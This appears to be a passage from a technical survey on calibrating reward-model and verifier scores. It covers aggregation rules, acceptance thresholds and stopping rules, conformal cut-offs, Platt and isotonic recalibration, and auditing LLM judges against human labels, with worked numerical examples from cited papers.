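*SCAN* (2025) added up the minimum scores of all solutions with the same answer, which worked better than picking the solution with the highest minimum score. But this kind of voting can choose the wrong answer even when the scores rank the solutions correctly. If one solution with the right answer scores 0.8 and three with the same wrong answer score 0.25 each, the right answer wins by 0.8 to 0.75. Replacing every score $p$ with $(1+p)/2$ keeps the solutions in the same order, but the wrong answer now wins by 1.875 to 0.9.

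*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) gives the clearest evidence that the best rule for combining step scores depends on what the scores mean. When the training labels were estimates of the chance of eventual success, the last step's score worked best for choosing among eight solutions. When people or an LLM judge had labelled each step as correct or incorrect, the product and the minimum did better. For four public reward models, more than 40% of solutions had their lowest score on the final step, which usually contains the answer. For these solutions, the minimum and the last-step rule give the same score, and the intermediate steps don't affect it.

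### Training on the size of a score

Even a single score can cause trouble if training uses its size. Zhang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *DDO-RM*, make the dependence explicit. Their method scores a fixed set of responses and trains the policy towards the target

$$q_i \propto p_i\, e^{\eta r_i/\tau},$$

where $p_i$ is the policy's current probability for response $i$, $r_i$ is its score, and $\eta$ and $\tau$ set the size of the step. This is the KL-regularised optimum over those responses, with $\beta = \tau/\eta$. Doubling the scores therefore has the same effect as doubling $\eta$. If two responses are equally likely and their scores differ by 2, the target with $\eta/\tau = 1$ is 88% to 12%. If the reward model exaggerates the difference to 4, the target is 98% to 2%.

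If a reward model exaggerates all score differences by the same factor, a developer can correct for this by choosing a larger $\tau$. No single $\tau$ works if the model exaggerates differences between answers about code and understates them for answers about cooking. The policy will then change too much on code and too little on cooking, even if the reward model ranks every pair of responses correctly.

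In a small test, the method ranked the preferred response higher in 56.0% of pairs, compared with 52.4% for direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The test doesn't show whether using the size of the scores helped, because only one method had a reward model.

GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, which avoids errors of scale but discards information that a calibrated score would provide. Eight solutions with probabilities spread between 0.90 and 0.91 get the same normalised rewards as eight spread in the same pattern between 0.1 and 0.9. In the first group, the policy may be learning mostly from noise.

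## Which acceptance thresholds and stopping rules break?

Many systems compare a score with a cut-off to decide whether to send a response, draw another or pass the question to a person. Suppose an acceptable answer is worth 1 to a company and an unacceptable one costs it 9. Sending an answer with approval probability $p$ is profitable on average only if $p - 9(1-p) > 0$, which means $p > 0.9$. A reward model that gives 0.4 to answers with a true approval rate of 0.1 does no harm here, because the company withholds them either way. But if it gives 0.92 to answers that people approve of 80% of the time, the company sends them all and loses money on average. The probabilities only have to fall on the correct side of the cut-off, so they need to be most accurate near it. Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt doesn't change which response best-of-N picks, but it can move every response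 across the cut-off.

### One cut-off, different prompts

Suppose a cut-off passes 90% of acceptable responses and 5% of unacceptable ones. The share of passing responses that are acceptable still depends on how many were acceptable before filtering. The table shows this for 1,000 responses.

| Share acceptable | Acceptable responses that pass | Unacceptable responses that pass | Acceptable share of the output |
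|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 25 | 95% |
| 10% | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 2% | 18 | 49 | 27% |

The scorer separates good responses from bad ones equally well in all three rows, so its AUROC could be the same in each. If its scores were calibrated for each prompt, the passing responses in the last row would score 0.27 on average, and a cut-off of 0.9 would reject most of them.

A common stopping rule is to draw responses until one passes. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for its success. If $a$ is the chance that a draw is acceptable and passes, and $s$ the chance that it passes at all, then the chance of sending an acceptable response within $N$ draws is

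$$\frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right).$$

The bracketed term is the chance that at least one response passes, and it approaches 1 as $N$ grows. The ratio $a/s$ is the share of the output that is acceptable, and drawing more responses does not raise it. On a prompt from the last row, ten draws produce a passing response half the time and a hundred produce one almost every time, but 73% of the passing responses are unacceptable.

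Retrying also changes the mix of prompts that get an answer. Suppose half of a chatbot's prompts are like the first row and half like the last. If it writes one response per prompt and sends only those that pass, 86% of the responses it sends are acceptable. If it keeps generating responses until one passes, every prompt gets an answer, and the figure drops to 61%. A developer who tested the cut-off on single responses would measure 86% but get 61% once the chatbot retries.

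Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this effect with programming problems. They drew up to 200 programs per problem, stopped at the first that passed a benchmark's standard tests, and checked it with a much larger set of tests. The share of wrong programs among those that passed rose with the number of attempts, because the easy problems were solved early and later draws went to hard ones. The rise was steep for Llama-3.1-70B but gradual for Code Llama, and Stroebl and colleagues found no explanation for the difference. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models, even if computation was free. At higher penalties, it was sometimes best not to try at all.

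A low limit works because repeated failure is evidence that the prompt is hard. In the example with two kinds of prompt, ten straight failures leave only a 0.3% chance that the prompt is an easy one, so whatever passes next is very likely wrong.

*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that drawing more samples did not close the gap between automatic marking and human checks of the solutions, and that false positives were more common on harder benchmarks.

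### Changing the model or the number of tries

A cut-off that suits one language model may not suit another. Iyengar compared wrong answers to mathematics problems from a small and a large Llama model. With a fixed cut-off, the large model's wrong answers passed more often than the small model's for 16 of 19 reward models. When Iyengar reset the cut-off for each language model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, the large model's wrong answers passed more often for only 9 of the 19, about what chance would produce. The large model's answers scored higher in general, so a developer who upgrades to it and keeps the old cut-off lets more wrong answers through.

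On one set of programming problems, 31% of GPT-4o's wrong programs passed the standard tests, compared with 1.5% for the much weaker Vicuna-7B. Stroebl and colleagues still found that passing programs were more often correct when they came from stronger models. This is possible because strong models write fewer wrong programs. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and a weak one 10%, and all their correct programs pass, then at these rates 97% of the strong model's passing programs are correct, compared with 88% of the weak model's.

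The best cut-off also depends on how many attempts the system gets. Iyengar tested an LLM judge that estimated whether a software fix would work. With one attempt per problem, rejecting fixes scored below 0.5 cut the share of solved problems from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected good fixes and there was no second attempt. These figures count an unsent fix as a failure, so the filter might still be worthwhile if a wrong fix were worse than none. A planning method fitted to labelled examples set no cut-off for one attempt, a lenient one for two and a stricter one for four or more.

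Using more judges does not reliably help. On a set of mathematics problems, a majority vote over nine calls to randomly chosen judges raised the acceptance rate from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct answers, but also from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong ones. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. On graduate-level science questions, the judges' mistakes overlapped less, and with 64 samples, nine calls raised the share of problems solved by 4.8 percentage points.

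### Stopping when another draw isn't worth it

Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, treat each draw as a purchase. Their method is based on a classic puzzle called Pandora's box, in which someone pays to open boxes with unknown prizes and keeps the best one. If the prizes $u$ all come from one known distribution and each box costs $c$, the optimal rule is to stop once the best prize reaches the value $\tau$ that solves

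$$E[\max(u-\tau,0)] = c.$$

At that point, the expected improvement in the best prize from opening another box equals the cost of opening it. For example, if a box has a 10% chance of containing 1 and otherwise contains less than 0.9, and opening it costs 0.01, then the threshold $\tau$ satisfies $0.1(1-\tau) = 0.01$, so one should stop once the best prize reaches 0.9.

Raw scores can't serve as prizes, because their level varies between prompts. Kalayci and colleagues therefore convert a score $v$ into an "acceptance rate",

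$$\min\big(2\,\sigma(v-\kappa),\,1\big),$$

where $\kappa$ is the 99th percentile of the policy's scores for that prompt. A response at $\kappa$ has an even chance of beating the benchmark under the Bradley-Terry model, and doubling this gives an acceptance rate of 1. Responses one, two and three points lower get 0.54, 0.24 and 0.09. Any constant added to the prompt's scores cancels.

The algorithm doesn't know the distribution of scores, so it estimates it while drawing:

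1. Draw a minimum number of responses, score them, and replace each score $r$ with $e^r$.
2. Fit an exponential curve to the values above the median, with upper and lower confidence bounds on its spread.
3. Use the lower bound to estimate $\kappa$ and the upper bound to estimate how much better the next draw could be.
4. Combine the two into an upper confidence bound on $\tau$. If the best response so far has an acceptance rate at or above this bound, return it. Otherwise draw another and repeat.

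In a second version, the developer sets a target acceptance rate instead of a cost. A target of 0.9 means stopping within 0.2 points of the estimated 99th percentile.

Kalayci and colleagues tested the method on 200 prompts with four language models and two reward models, drawing 960 responses for each combination. For targets of 0.75 and above, it needed 15–35% fewer draws than the fixed N that reached the same average acceptance rate. For most cost settings, it found the higher-scoring response in more than 54% of comparisons with equal numbers of draws, counting ties as half.

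These are savings if the aim is a high score. But Kalayci and colleagues say the acceptance rate approximates the chance that a user accepts the response, and no one checked it against people's judgments. They calculated it from the same reward model scores that the algorithm used. The doubling is an assumption about users and doesn't follow from the Bradley-Terry model. By construction, about 1% of responses to every prompt have an acceptance rate of 1, even if people would approve of none of them.

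Acceptance rates also depend on the spread of the scores. If the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, an average response has an acceptance rate of 0.18. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the rate is 0.88, although people might approve of the average response equally often in both cases. Doubling all the scores would also lower every acceptance rate that is below 1, which changes when the algorithm stops.

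### Raising the bar with each batch

Rho and Lee's stopping rule, "best of mini-N in-loop", draws responses in small batches and stops once the best one so far scores above a cut-off. The scores have a real zero point because labellers could reject every response. A score above zero means that a labeller would be more likely to accept the response than reject it.

Keeping the cut-off at zero is risky because every extra draw is another chance for a bad response to get a high score by mistake. In Rho and Lee's test, standard best-of-N rated an unacceptable winner as acceptable 104 times with one draw per prompt and 210 times with 32. They therefore raise the cut-off as the number of draws grows.

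They start with prompts on which the policy hardly ever succeeds. Let $F(r)$ be the share of responses to these hard prompts that score at most $r$. A single response stays at or below zero with probability $F(0)$. The best of $N$ independent responses stays at or below a cut-off $\tau_N$ only if all of them do, which has probability $F(\tau_N)^N$. Rho and Lee require the two probabilities to be equal:

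$$F(\tau_N)^N = F(0), \quad \text{so} \quad \tau_N = F^{-1}\big(F(0)^{1/N}\big),$$

or zero if the result is negative. If 95% of the responses to hard prompts score below zero, the cut-off for 16 draws is at the 99.7th percentile of their scores. The chance that something passes is then 5%, the same as with one draw and a cut-off of zero.

The equation covers a single check, but the method checks after every batch. With two batches of 16, the chance that something passes at either check is $1 - 0.95^{1.5}$, or about 7%. With eight batches of four, the chance is about 13%. The correction therefore slows the growth of false acceptances but doesn't stop it.

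In the experiment, the cut-off was 0.60 after 16 draws and 0.75 after 32, which correspond to acceptance probabilities of 65% and 68%. The table covers 2,000 test cases and compares a budget of 32 draws with two batches of 16, using either the rising cut-off or a constant cut-off of zero.

| Method | Accepted responses that were acceptable | Acceptable responses accepted | Unacceptable responses accepted |
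|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 32, cut-off at zero | 88.0% | 95.4% | 54.1% |
| Two batches, rising cut-off | 94.3% | 65.7% | 15.8% |
| Two batches, cut-off at zero | 87.0% | 95.4% | 54.0% |

The rising cut-off reduced false acceptances from 210 to 63, but it also withheld 44% of all winners, and most of those withheld were acceptable. The constant cut-off made no similar reduction in false acceptances, but it cut the average time from 7.98 to 6.16 seconds. The headline gains of 70% fewer false acceptances and 22% less time therefore come from two different settings.

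The 94.3% depends on the test prompts, where about 80% of the winners were acceptable. If only 10% were acceptable and the other two rates stayed the same, 32% of the accepted responses would be acceptable.

Rho and Lee's method of choosing hard prompts is also flawed. They drew 150 responses to each of 500 prompts and counted a prompt as hard if significantly fewer than 5% of its responses scored above zero. Those scores came from the reward model itself, so if it overrates bad responses to a prompt, the prompt looks easy and drops out of the sample, although it is exactly the kind of prompt the cut-off should guard against. Because a sentiment classifier stood in for the labellers, the error rates are also weak evidence about people's judgments.

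### Deciding in advance how many solutions to draw

A probability of success can also set the number of draws before the first one. If each solution is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others, then $N$ solutions include at least one correct one with probability $1-(1-p)^N$. To make this at least $C$, one needs

$$N \ge \frac{\log(1-C)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

For $C = 0.99$, this gives 7 draws if $p = 0.5$ and 90 if $p = 0.05$. Overestimating $p$ therefore makes the system draw too few solutions. If the estimate is 0.5 but the true value is 0.05, the system draws 7 solutions and has a 30% chance of a correct one instead of 99%.

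Park and colleagues used this formula with process reward models. They first measured how far the scores were from the true chance of success, which they estimated by having the language model continue from each step eight times. MATH500 is a set of competition problems similar to the reward model's training data, and AIME is a much harder competition. The table gives the ECE for a leading Qwen reward model before and after recalibration.

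| Language model | MATH500, before | MATH500, after | AIME, before | AIME, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.236 | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.237 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 0.078 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.098 | 0.086 | 0.355 | 0.098 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.110 | 0.086 | 0.508 | 0.069 |

Nearly all of the error was overestimation. On MATH500 it was worst for the weakest models, as Park and colleagues stress. On AIME the order was reversed, and the error was largest for R1-Qwen-7B, which solved far more of these problems than the Llama models. A plausible reason is that a stronger model's wrong attempts at very hard problems look more convincing than a weak model's.

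To recalibrate the scores, Park and colleagues fine-tuned the reward model for each language model on solutions to 500 other problems. They trained it to predict quantiles of the chance of success instead of a single estimate. For the 10% quantile, the loss is 0.9 per unit of overestimate and 0.1 per unit of underestimate. A prediction that is 0.2 too high therefore has a loss of 0.18, and one that is 0.2 too low has a loss of 0.02, so the best prediction is one that the true chance exceeds 90% of the time. Simpler corrections that apply one function to every score worked for some weak models on MATH500 but generally failed on AIME, because they couldn't take the problem into account.

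The recalibrated 10% quantile then set the number of draws, up to 64, and the original score picked the winner.

| Problems | Language model | One draw | Best of 64 | Adaptive, original scores | Adaptive, recalibrated | Share of 64 draws used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 47.6% | 22.8% | 46.2% | 64% |
| MATH500 | Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.9% | 85.4% | 79.9% | 83.7% | 23% |
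| MATH500 | R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 86.4% | 75.7% | 85.7% | 31% |
| AIME | Qwen-2.5-7B | 8.9% | 11.7% | 9.2% | 18.9% | 91% |
| AIME | R1-Qwen-7B | 14.1% | 26.7% | 14.3% | 18.0% | 96% |

With the original scores, the formula gave barely more than one draw per problem for every language model, and nearly all the benefit of sampling disappeared. This is the clearest case of a rule that fails only because of calibration, since the same reward model ranks solutions well enough to raise Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy from 22.6% to 47.6%. Recalibration restored most of the accuracy on MATH500 with a quarter to two-thirds of the compute. On AIME it saved little compute, and the accuracies are noisy because there are only 60 problems.

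Park and colleagues also applied the idea to beam search, which extends several partial solutions and keeps the most promising. R1-Qwen-7B solved 87.4% of the MATH500 problems with 37% of the usual computation, compared with 82.8% for the full search, but this was a single run.

The system delivers much less than its 99% target suggests. The target is the chance that at least one draw is correct, which equals accuracy only if the reward model always picks out a correct solution and $N$ has no upper limit. The formula also draws the most samples for the hardest problems, where Stroebl and colleagues found that extra attempts are most likely to end in a wrong program that passes. If a wrong answer is worse than no answer, a very low estimate of $p$ is a reason to give up, an option that Park and colleagues mention but did not test.

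### Cut-offs in training

Thresholds also decide which reward a policy learns from. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on an earlier family of chatbots, describes separate reward models for safety and helpfulness, with scores $R_s$ and $R_h$ between 0 and 1. In reinforcement learning, the reward was

$$R = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt was tagged as risky or } R_s < 0.15, \\ R_h & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

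On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses that the 0.15 cut-off flagged were unsafe (its precision), and it flagged 55% of the unsafe responses (its recall). The policy received the full helpfulness reward for the other 45% of unsafe responses unless the prompt was tagged.

The reward jumps at the safety cut-off, as it does with a hard veto in a rubric. A response with a helpfulness score of 0.9 gets a reward of 0.9 if its safety score is 0.16, but a reward of 0.14 if its safety score is 0.14.

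Precision, the share of flagged responses that are unsafe, also falls as training makes unsafe responses rarer. If half of the test responses were unsafe, the reported figures imply that the cut-off flagged about 7% of the safe ones. If the cut-off keeps flagging the same shares of safe and unsafe responses, precision drops to 14% once only 2% of the policy's responses are unsafe. Most flagged responses would then be safe, and penalising them could make the policy overcautious.

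Meta's researchers compared the scores with three annotators' ratings on a seven-point scale and described the reward models as well calibrated overall. Such a comparison can show that better responses get higher scores, but not that a response with a safety score of 0.15 has a 15% chance of being safe.

Developers also use cut-offs to build training sets, keeping only solutions that pass a check. On problems like those in the last row of the first table, 73% of the solutions they keep would be wrong. Stroebl and colleagues suspect that weak models paired with imperfect checks can't produce data good enough to train competitive reasoning models.

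### Conformal cut-offs

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing a cut-off with a guaranteed error rate, whatever the scores mean. Suppose a developer wants to accept at most 5% of unacceptable responses. They collect 199 responses that people have judged unacceptable, sort them by score and accept only responses that score above the 190th lowest. In general, with $n$ such responses and an error rate of $\alpha$, the cut-off is the score at rank

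$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

a formula given in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026).

The proof uses only the scores' ranks. If there are no ties, a new unacceptable response is equally likely to take any of the 200 positions in a ranking of itself and the 199 old ones. It passes only if it ranks in the top ten, which happens with probability 5%. The scores don't have to be calibrated or even informative. A random scorer also satisfies the guarantee, but it rejects 95% of the acceptable responses. *ConformalGuard* (2026), a paper on filtering emails, points out that the procedure doesn't make a scorer any better at telling cases apart.

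This guarantee limits the share of unacceptable responses that pass, but most of the responses that pass can still be unacceptable. With the scorer in the first table, exactly 5% of unacceptable responses pass in every row, yet in one row they make up 73% of the responses that pass.

Another version limits the share of all problems on which the system gives a wrong answer. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) applies it to language models that solve problems. With 199 labelled problems and a limit of 5%, the threshold is the tenth-highest confidence among the wrong answers, and the system accepts only answers above it. On average, at most 5% of all problems then end in an accepted wrong answer. A system that answers only 10% of the problems could meet this limit and still get half of its answers wrong.

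Both versions assume exchangeability, meaning the old cases and the new one could be swapped without changing the probabilities. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* shows that this assumption holds if the problems are exchangeable and the procedures for generating, scoring and grading answers stay fixed. Training the policy changes how it generates answers, so the old responses no longer show where a new one is likely to rank. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same problem in automatic control, where updating the controllers can change the scores that the guarantee covered.

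The damage depends on how much the distribution changes. *ConformalGuard* shows that the error rate is at most $\alpha + \varepsilon$ if the old and new distributions differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in total variation. Total variation is the largest difference in the probability the two distributions give to any event. A shift of 0.3 could therefore raise a 5% error rate to as much as 35%. The old data alone aren't enough to calculate $\varepsilon$.

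Small changes can break an acceptance threshold. In an experiment in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), a cut-off set for an error rate of at most 10% gave an error rate of 20.3% when the researchers changed the prompt template to ask for reasoning. A new cut-off based on examples with that template lowered the rate to 6.7%. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) reports a failure that occurred without any change to the question. When other language models unanimously gave a wrong answer, a model often abandoned its own correct one, and the scores shifted.

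Choosing the highest-scoring of several responses breaks exchangeability, even without any training. If each unacceptable response has a 5% chance of passing, and all the responses sampled are unacceptable, the best of ten passes 40% of the time and the best of a hundred passes 99% of the time. A developer can avoid this by setting the cut-off using unacceptable best-of-100 winners instead of single responses. The guarantee then covers both sampling and selection, as long as the policy and the number of responses sampled stay the same.

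### Percentile cut-offs

A developer who accepts the top 10% of responses by score needs the scores to rank responses correctly, but they don't have to be probabilities. A percentile cut-off controls how many responses pass, which is useful when, for example, an editor has time to read only fifty answers a day.

Accepting the ten highest-scoring of 100 responses does not set a minimum quality. If only 2 of the 100 are acceptable, at most 2 of the ten accepted will be, even with a perfect ranking. If all 100 are acceptable, the rule still rejects 90 of them.

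Developers also have to update a percentile threshold as scores change. Suppose a developer finds the score that marks the top 10% and keeps using it while training raises all the scores by one standard deviation. If the scores are normally distributed, 39% of responses now pass. The threshold has become a fixed cut-off, and the developer needs new human judgements to know whether the additional responses should pass.

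## Can recalibration and auditing keep the scores trustworthy?

A developer who wants an approval probability for each response, not just a cut-off, can have people judge some responses and then fit a function that converts scores into approval rates. The two usual methods are Platt scaling and isotonic regression.

### Two ways to recalibrate

Suppose a reward model gives ten responses raw scores of 1 through 10, one score each. People reject the responses scored 1, 2, 4, 5 and 8 and approve the rest.

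Platt scaling converts a score $s$ into the probability $\sigma(as+b)$, with $a$ and $b$ fitted to minimise the cross-entropy loss on the labelled responses. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, the response scored 8 gets a probability of 0.9997. Because that response was rejected, it alone adds 8.0 to the loss. The total loss is lowest at about $a = 0.44$ and $b = -2.44$, where a score of 5.5 gives a 50% probability of approval.

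Isotonic regression finds the best-fitting curve that never falls:

1. Sort the responses by score and start with an estimate of 1 for each approval and 0 for each rejection.
2. Wherever an estimate is higher than the next one up, replace both with their average.
3. Repeat, averaging whole groups where necessary, until the estimates never fall.

Here people approved the response scored 3 but rejected the one scored 4, so both get 1/2. That is higher than the 0 for the response scored 5, so all three get 1/3. The responses scored 6, 7 and 8 get 2/3 in the same way.

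| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Platt scaling | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Isotonic regression | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |

Platt scaling assumes that the log-odds of approval rise linearly with the score. This is true if, for example, acceptable and unacceptable responses both have normally distributed scores with the same spread. Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of approval. It can therefore fit curves of many shapes, but it also fits chance results. If the two highest-scoring responses were both approved, it gives scores that high a 100% probability of approval.

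Platt scaling needs fewer labels than isotonic regression because it fits only two numbers. If its assumption holds, the standard error for a typical response with an 80% chance of approval is about 6 percentage points with 100 labels and 2 points with 1,000. So the 100 labels that Agnihotri and Kapoor used on their benchmarks are enough for a rough correction. Isotonic regression estimates each flat stretch of the curve from its own labels. At an approval rate of 80%, a standard error of 5 points takes 64 labels per stretch, or 640 for a curve with ten equally precise stretches.

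The labelled sample also has to resemble the responses the developer will score later. Landesberg and Narayan tested this on pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, where the first answer had won 51% of the time. When they fitted the correction to a sample with 30% wins, the estimated win rate was 14 points too low. With 70% wins, it was 14 points too high. An older method, which uses only the judge's error rates on wins and on losses, stayed within 0.7 points. But it was less precise when the sample's share of wins matched that of the full data, with a typical error of 3.2 points instead of 0.9.

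### What a new scale can't fix

Neither Platt scaling nor isotonic regression can move a response above one that had outscored it. Platt scaling keeps the order as long as $a$ is positive, and isotonic regression can only keep it or create ties. On the ten responses in the table, these ties raise the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.88, but the curve was fitted to the same ten labels, so the improvement may not carry over to new responses. If approval falls at the highest scores, as the normal model predicted for one Skywork reward model, Platt scaling still predicts rising approval there, and isotonic regression averages the high and low approval rates together.

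Recalibrating on the score alone gives responses with the same score the same probability, even if people approve of them less often on hard prompts than on easy ones. The remedy is to use more information than the score. Park and colleagues, for instance, retrained a process reward model so that its correction could depend on the problem. Landesberg and Narayan used response length as well as the score, because LLM judges often favour long answers. This raised the share of pairs of policies that they ranked correctly from 91.8% to 94.4%, though the typical error in the policies' estimated quality rose slightly, from 0.022 to 0.026.

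Scores outside the labelled range are a third problem, and training tends to produce them. No one has judged any response scored above 10 in the example, but for a response scored 14, the Platt formula gives 98% by extending a line, and isotonic regression gives 100% by repeating the last value. Landesberg and Narayan suggest not reporting a policy's absolute quality if more than 5% of its scores lie outside the labelled range and the fitted curve is flat at the ends.

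### Adjusting the scores of overrated models

A reward model can be fairly accurate in general and still overrate particular language models. In *CHARM*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared five reward models' average scores for various language models with those language models' ratings on Chatbot Arena. The scores mostly rose with the ratings, but some language models scored far too high. One of them, the small model Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, sometimes outscored much better-rated models. The overrated models had all gone through preference training, which may have taught them patterns that raise reward scores.

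The correction rests on a consistency argument. Arena ratings imply how often visitors would prefer one model's answers to another's, and a reward model that matches human preferences should predict the same win rate. The procedure has four steps:

1. Have an overrated model $O$ and a reference model $R$ answer the same 20,000 prompts, and score the answers.
2. Calculate the win rate that the ratings imply, $P = 1/\big(1+10^{(\text{Elo}_R-\text{Elo}_O)/400}\big)$.
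3. Find the offset $\Delta$ for which the average of $\sigma(s_O + \Delta - s_R)$ over the prompts equals $P$.
4. In each pair, label the answer with the higher adjusted score as the preferred one, and train the reward model further on these labels.

For example, if the overrated model's rating is 100 points lower, it should win 36% of the time. A reward model that scores it one point higher on every prompt predicts 73%, so the offset would have to be −1.58.

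The largest improvement was for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, whose accuracy on the chat part of RM-Bench rose from 68.7% to 73.9%. Its average over the whole benchmark rose from 69.9% to 71.5%, compared with 70.0% after training on the same pairs without the offset. The predicted win rates also moved closer to the Arena's, including for two language models left out of the correction. The reward model with the smallest initial mismatch got slightly worse.

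The method adjusts only one average, which many wrong reward models could match. For Skywork, the mismatch with the Arena was nearly three times as large on factual questions as on mathematics, and a separate offset for each of six categories raised average accuracy from 71.4% to 72.3%. A single offset can also overcorrect. Emojis appeared 2.4 times as often in the answers labelled as preferred as in the others before the adjustment, and 0.6 times as often afterwards.

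The more basic difficulty in getting approval probabilities is that Arena ratings are relative and have no zero point. The fourth step also keeps only which answer won, so nothing ensures that the retrained model's probabilities are right, and Zhu and colleagues didn't measure its calibration error. A policy in the middle of training has no Arena rating.

### Reweighting old comparisons

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a correction that follows the policy during training without any new labels. It reuses the original comparisons but gives more weight to those between responses that the current policy is likely to write. For a pair with chosen response $y_c$ and rejected response $y_r$, the weight is

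$$w = \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)\,\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_c \mid x)\,\pi_0(y_r \mid x)}.$$

If the current policy is three times as likely as the base policy to write one response and half as likely to write the other, the pair gets a weight of 1.5 (3 × 0.5).

The consistency argument is that, on average, the weighted loss on the base policy's pairs equals the ordinary loss on the current policy's pairs:

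$$E_{\pi_0}[\,w\,\ell\,] = E_{\pi}[\,\ell\,].$$

The probability that people prefer one given response to another doesn't depend on which policy wrote them, so it cancels out of the weight. With enough comparisons, weighted training therefore produces the reward model that best fits preferences among the current policy's responses instead of the base policy's.

Recalculating the weights after every update would take too much computation, so the researchers work in stages. They train the reward model on the original comparisons, train the policy for 100,000 samples, recalculate the weights, retrain the reward model and continue. At each stage, the KL penalty penalizes the policy for moving away from the previous stage's policy instead of the base policy.

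For a one-billion-parameter summarization model, three stages raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% under standard PPO to 73.6%, averaged over three runs. Training took 653 minutes instead of 549 on one hardware setup. An AI reward model supplied the training labels and judged the results, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would prefer the new summaries. In a separate test, GPT-4.1 nano did both the labeling and the judging, and the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

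It is doubtful how much of the improvement comes from the weights. The researchers tested the parts of the method in single runs.

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 59.6% |
| Original reward model, new reference for the KL penalty | 67.5% |
| Full method, reward model retrained once | 68.6% |
| Full method, reward model retrained twice | 71.7% |

Changing the reference for the KL penalty accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points. The weights were almost equal, because the researchers raised them to the power of 0.001 to keep them from varying wildly. If the policy becomes twice as likely to write each of a response's 100 tokens, the raw ratio for that response is about $10^{30}$, but raising it to that power gives 1.07. The consistency argument doesn't cover weights flattened like this.

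Full weights would be impractical. The bound on the reward model's excess loss grows in proportion to the largest weight and shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so offsetting a tenfold larger weight takes a hundred times as many comparisons. Landesberg and Narayan had the same problem when they tried to estimate new policies' quality by reweighting one policy's responses. A few huge weights dominated, so 4,961 responses carried about as much information as 20 to 35 equally weighted ones. Smoothing made the weights much more even, but the estimates still ranked only 47% of pairs of policies correctly, slightly worse than guessing. This was partly because the probability data from the models' provider was unreliable. But even in a simulation with exact probabilities, a moderate change of policy left almost no useful overlap between the old and new policies once responses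 reached 400 tokens.

Off-policy correction also requires the base policy's probability for every response in the comparisons, which a developer may not have for data from other models. The method still learns from comparisons, so it provides no zero point. The paper measures win rates and reward, not calibration.

### Testing the correction on each new policy

In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan use a small number of fresh labels to test whether a correction fitted to one policy's responses still works for each new policy. They focus mainly on a policy's average quality.

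Let $f$ be the fitted function from judge scores to outcomes, and $Y$ the true outcome. The residual $Y - f$ is the amount by which a response turns out better than predicted. For a new policy $\pi'$,

$$E_{\pi'}[Y] - E_{\pi'}[f] = E_{\pi'}[Y - f].$$

The estimate of the policy's average quality is therefore right exactly when the mean residual is zero. An auditor can label a random sample of the new policy's responses and use a t-test to check whether the mean residual differs from zero. Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 labels per policy. If it differs significantly, the developer should refit the correction with labels from that policy or refuse to state its absolute quality.

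They tried this on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, and five policies answered every prompt. The base policy was Llama 3.3 70B. The others were the same model with a different random seed, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, the 70B model with a different system prompt, and a model instructed to be unhelpful. GPT-4.1 nano, a cheap judge, scored all the responses. GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, rated them from 0 to 100. The researchers rescaled these ratings to between 0 and 1 and treated them as the truth.

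Evaluators usually report a policy's quality as the average of the judge's scores, with a 95% confidence interval. In 50 repetitions with different random samples, none of these intervals contained the true value (0% coverage). The intervals account only for random variation in which prompts are sampled, which with 5,000 prompts gives a standard error of at most 0.007. The judge's bias produced a typical error of 0.083, and using more prompts doesn't reduce it.

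Fitting $f$ cut the typical error by 72%, but intervals computed as if $f$ were exact were still too narrow. They contained the true value only 15% to 52% of the time, depending on the numbers of prompts and labels. Two further steps raised this coverage to about 95%. The first adds the average residual on the labelled responses to the estimate, calculating each residual with a version of $f$ fitted without that response. The second repeats the whole calculation on 2,000 random resamples of the data, refitting $f$ each time, so that the interval includes the uncertainty about $f$. These coverage figures exclude the unhelpful policy, for which the method isn't supposed to work.

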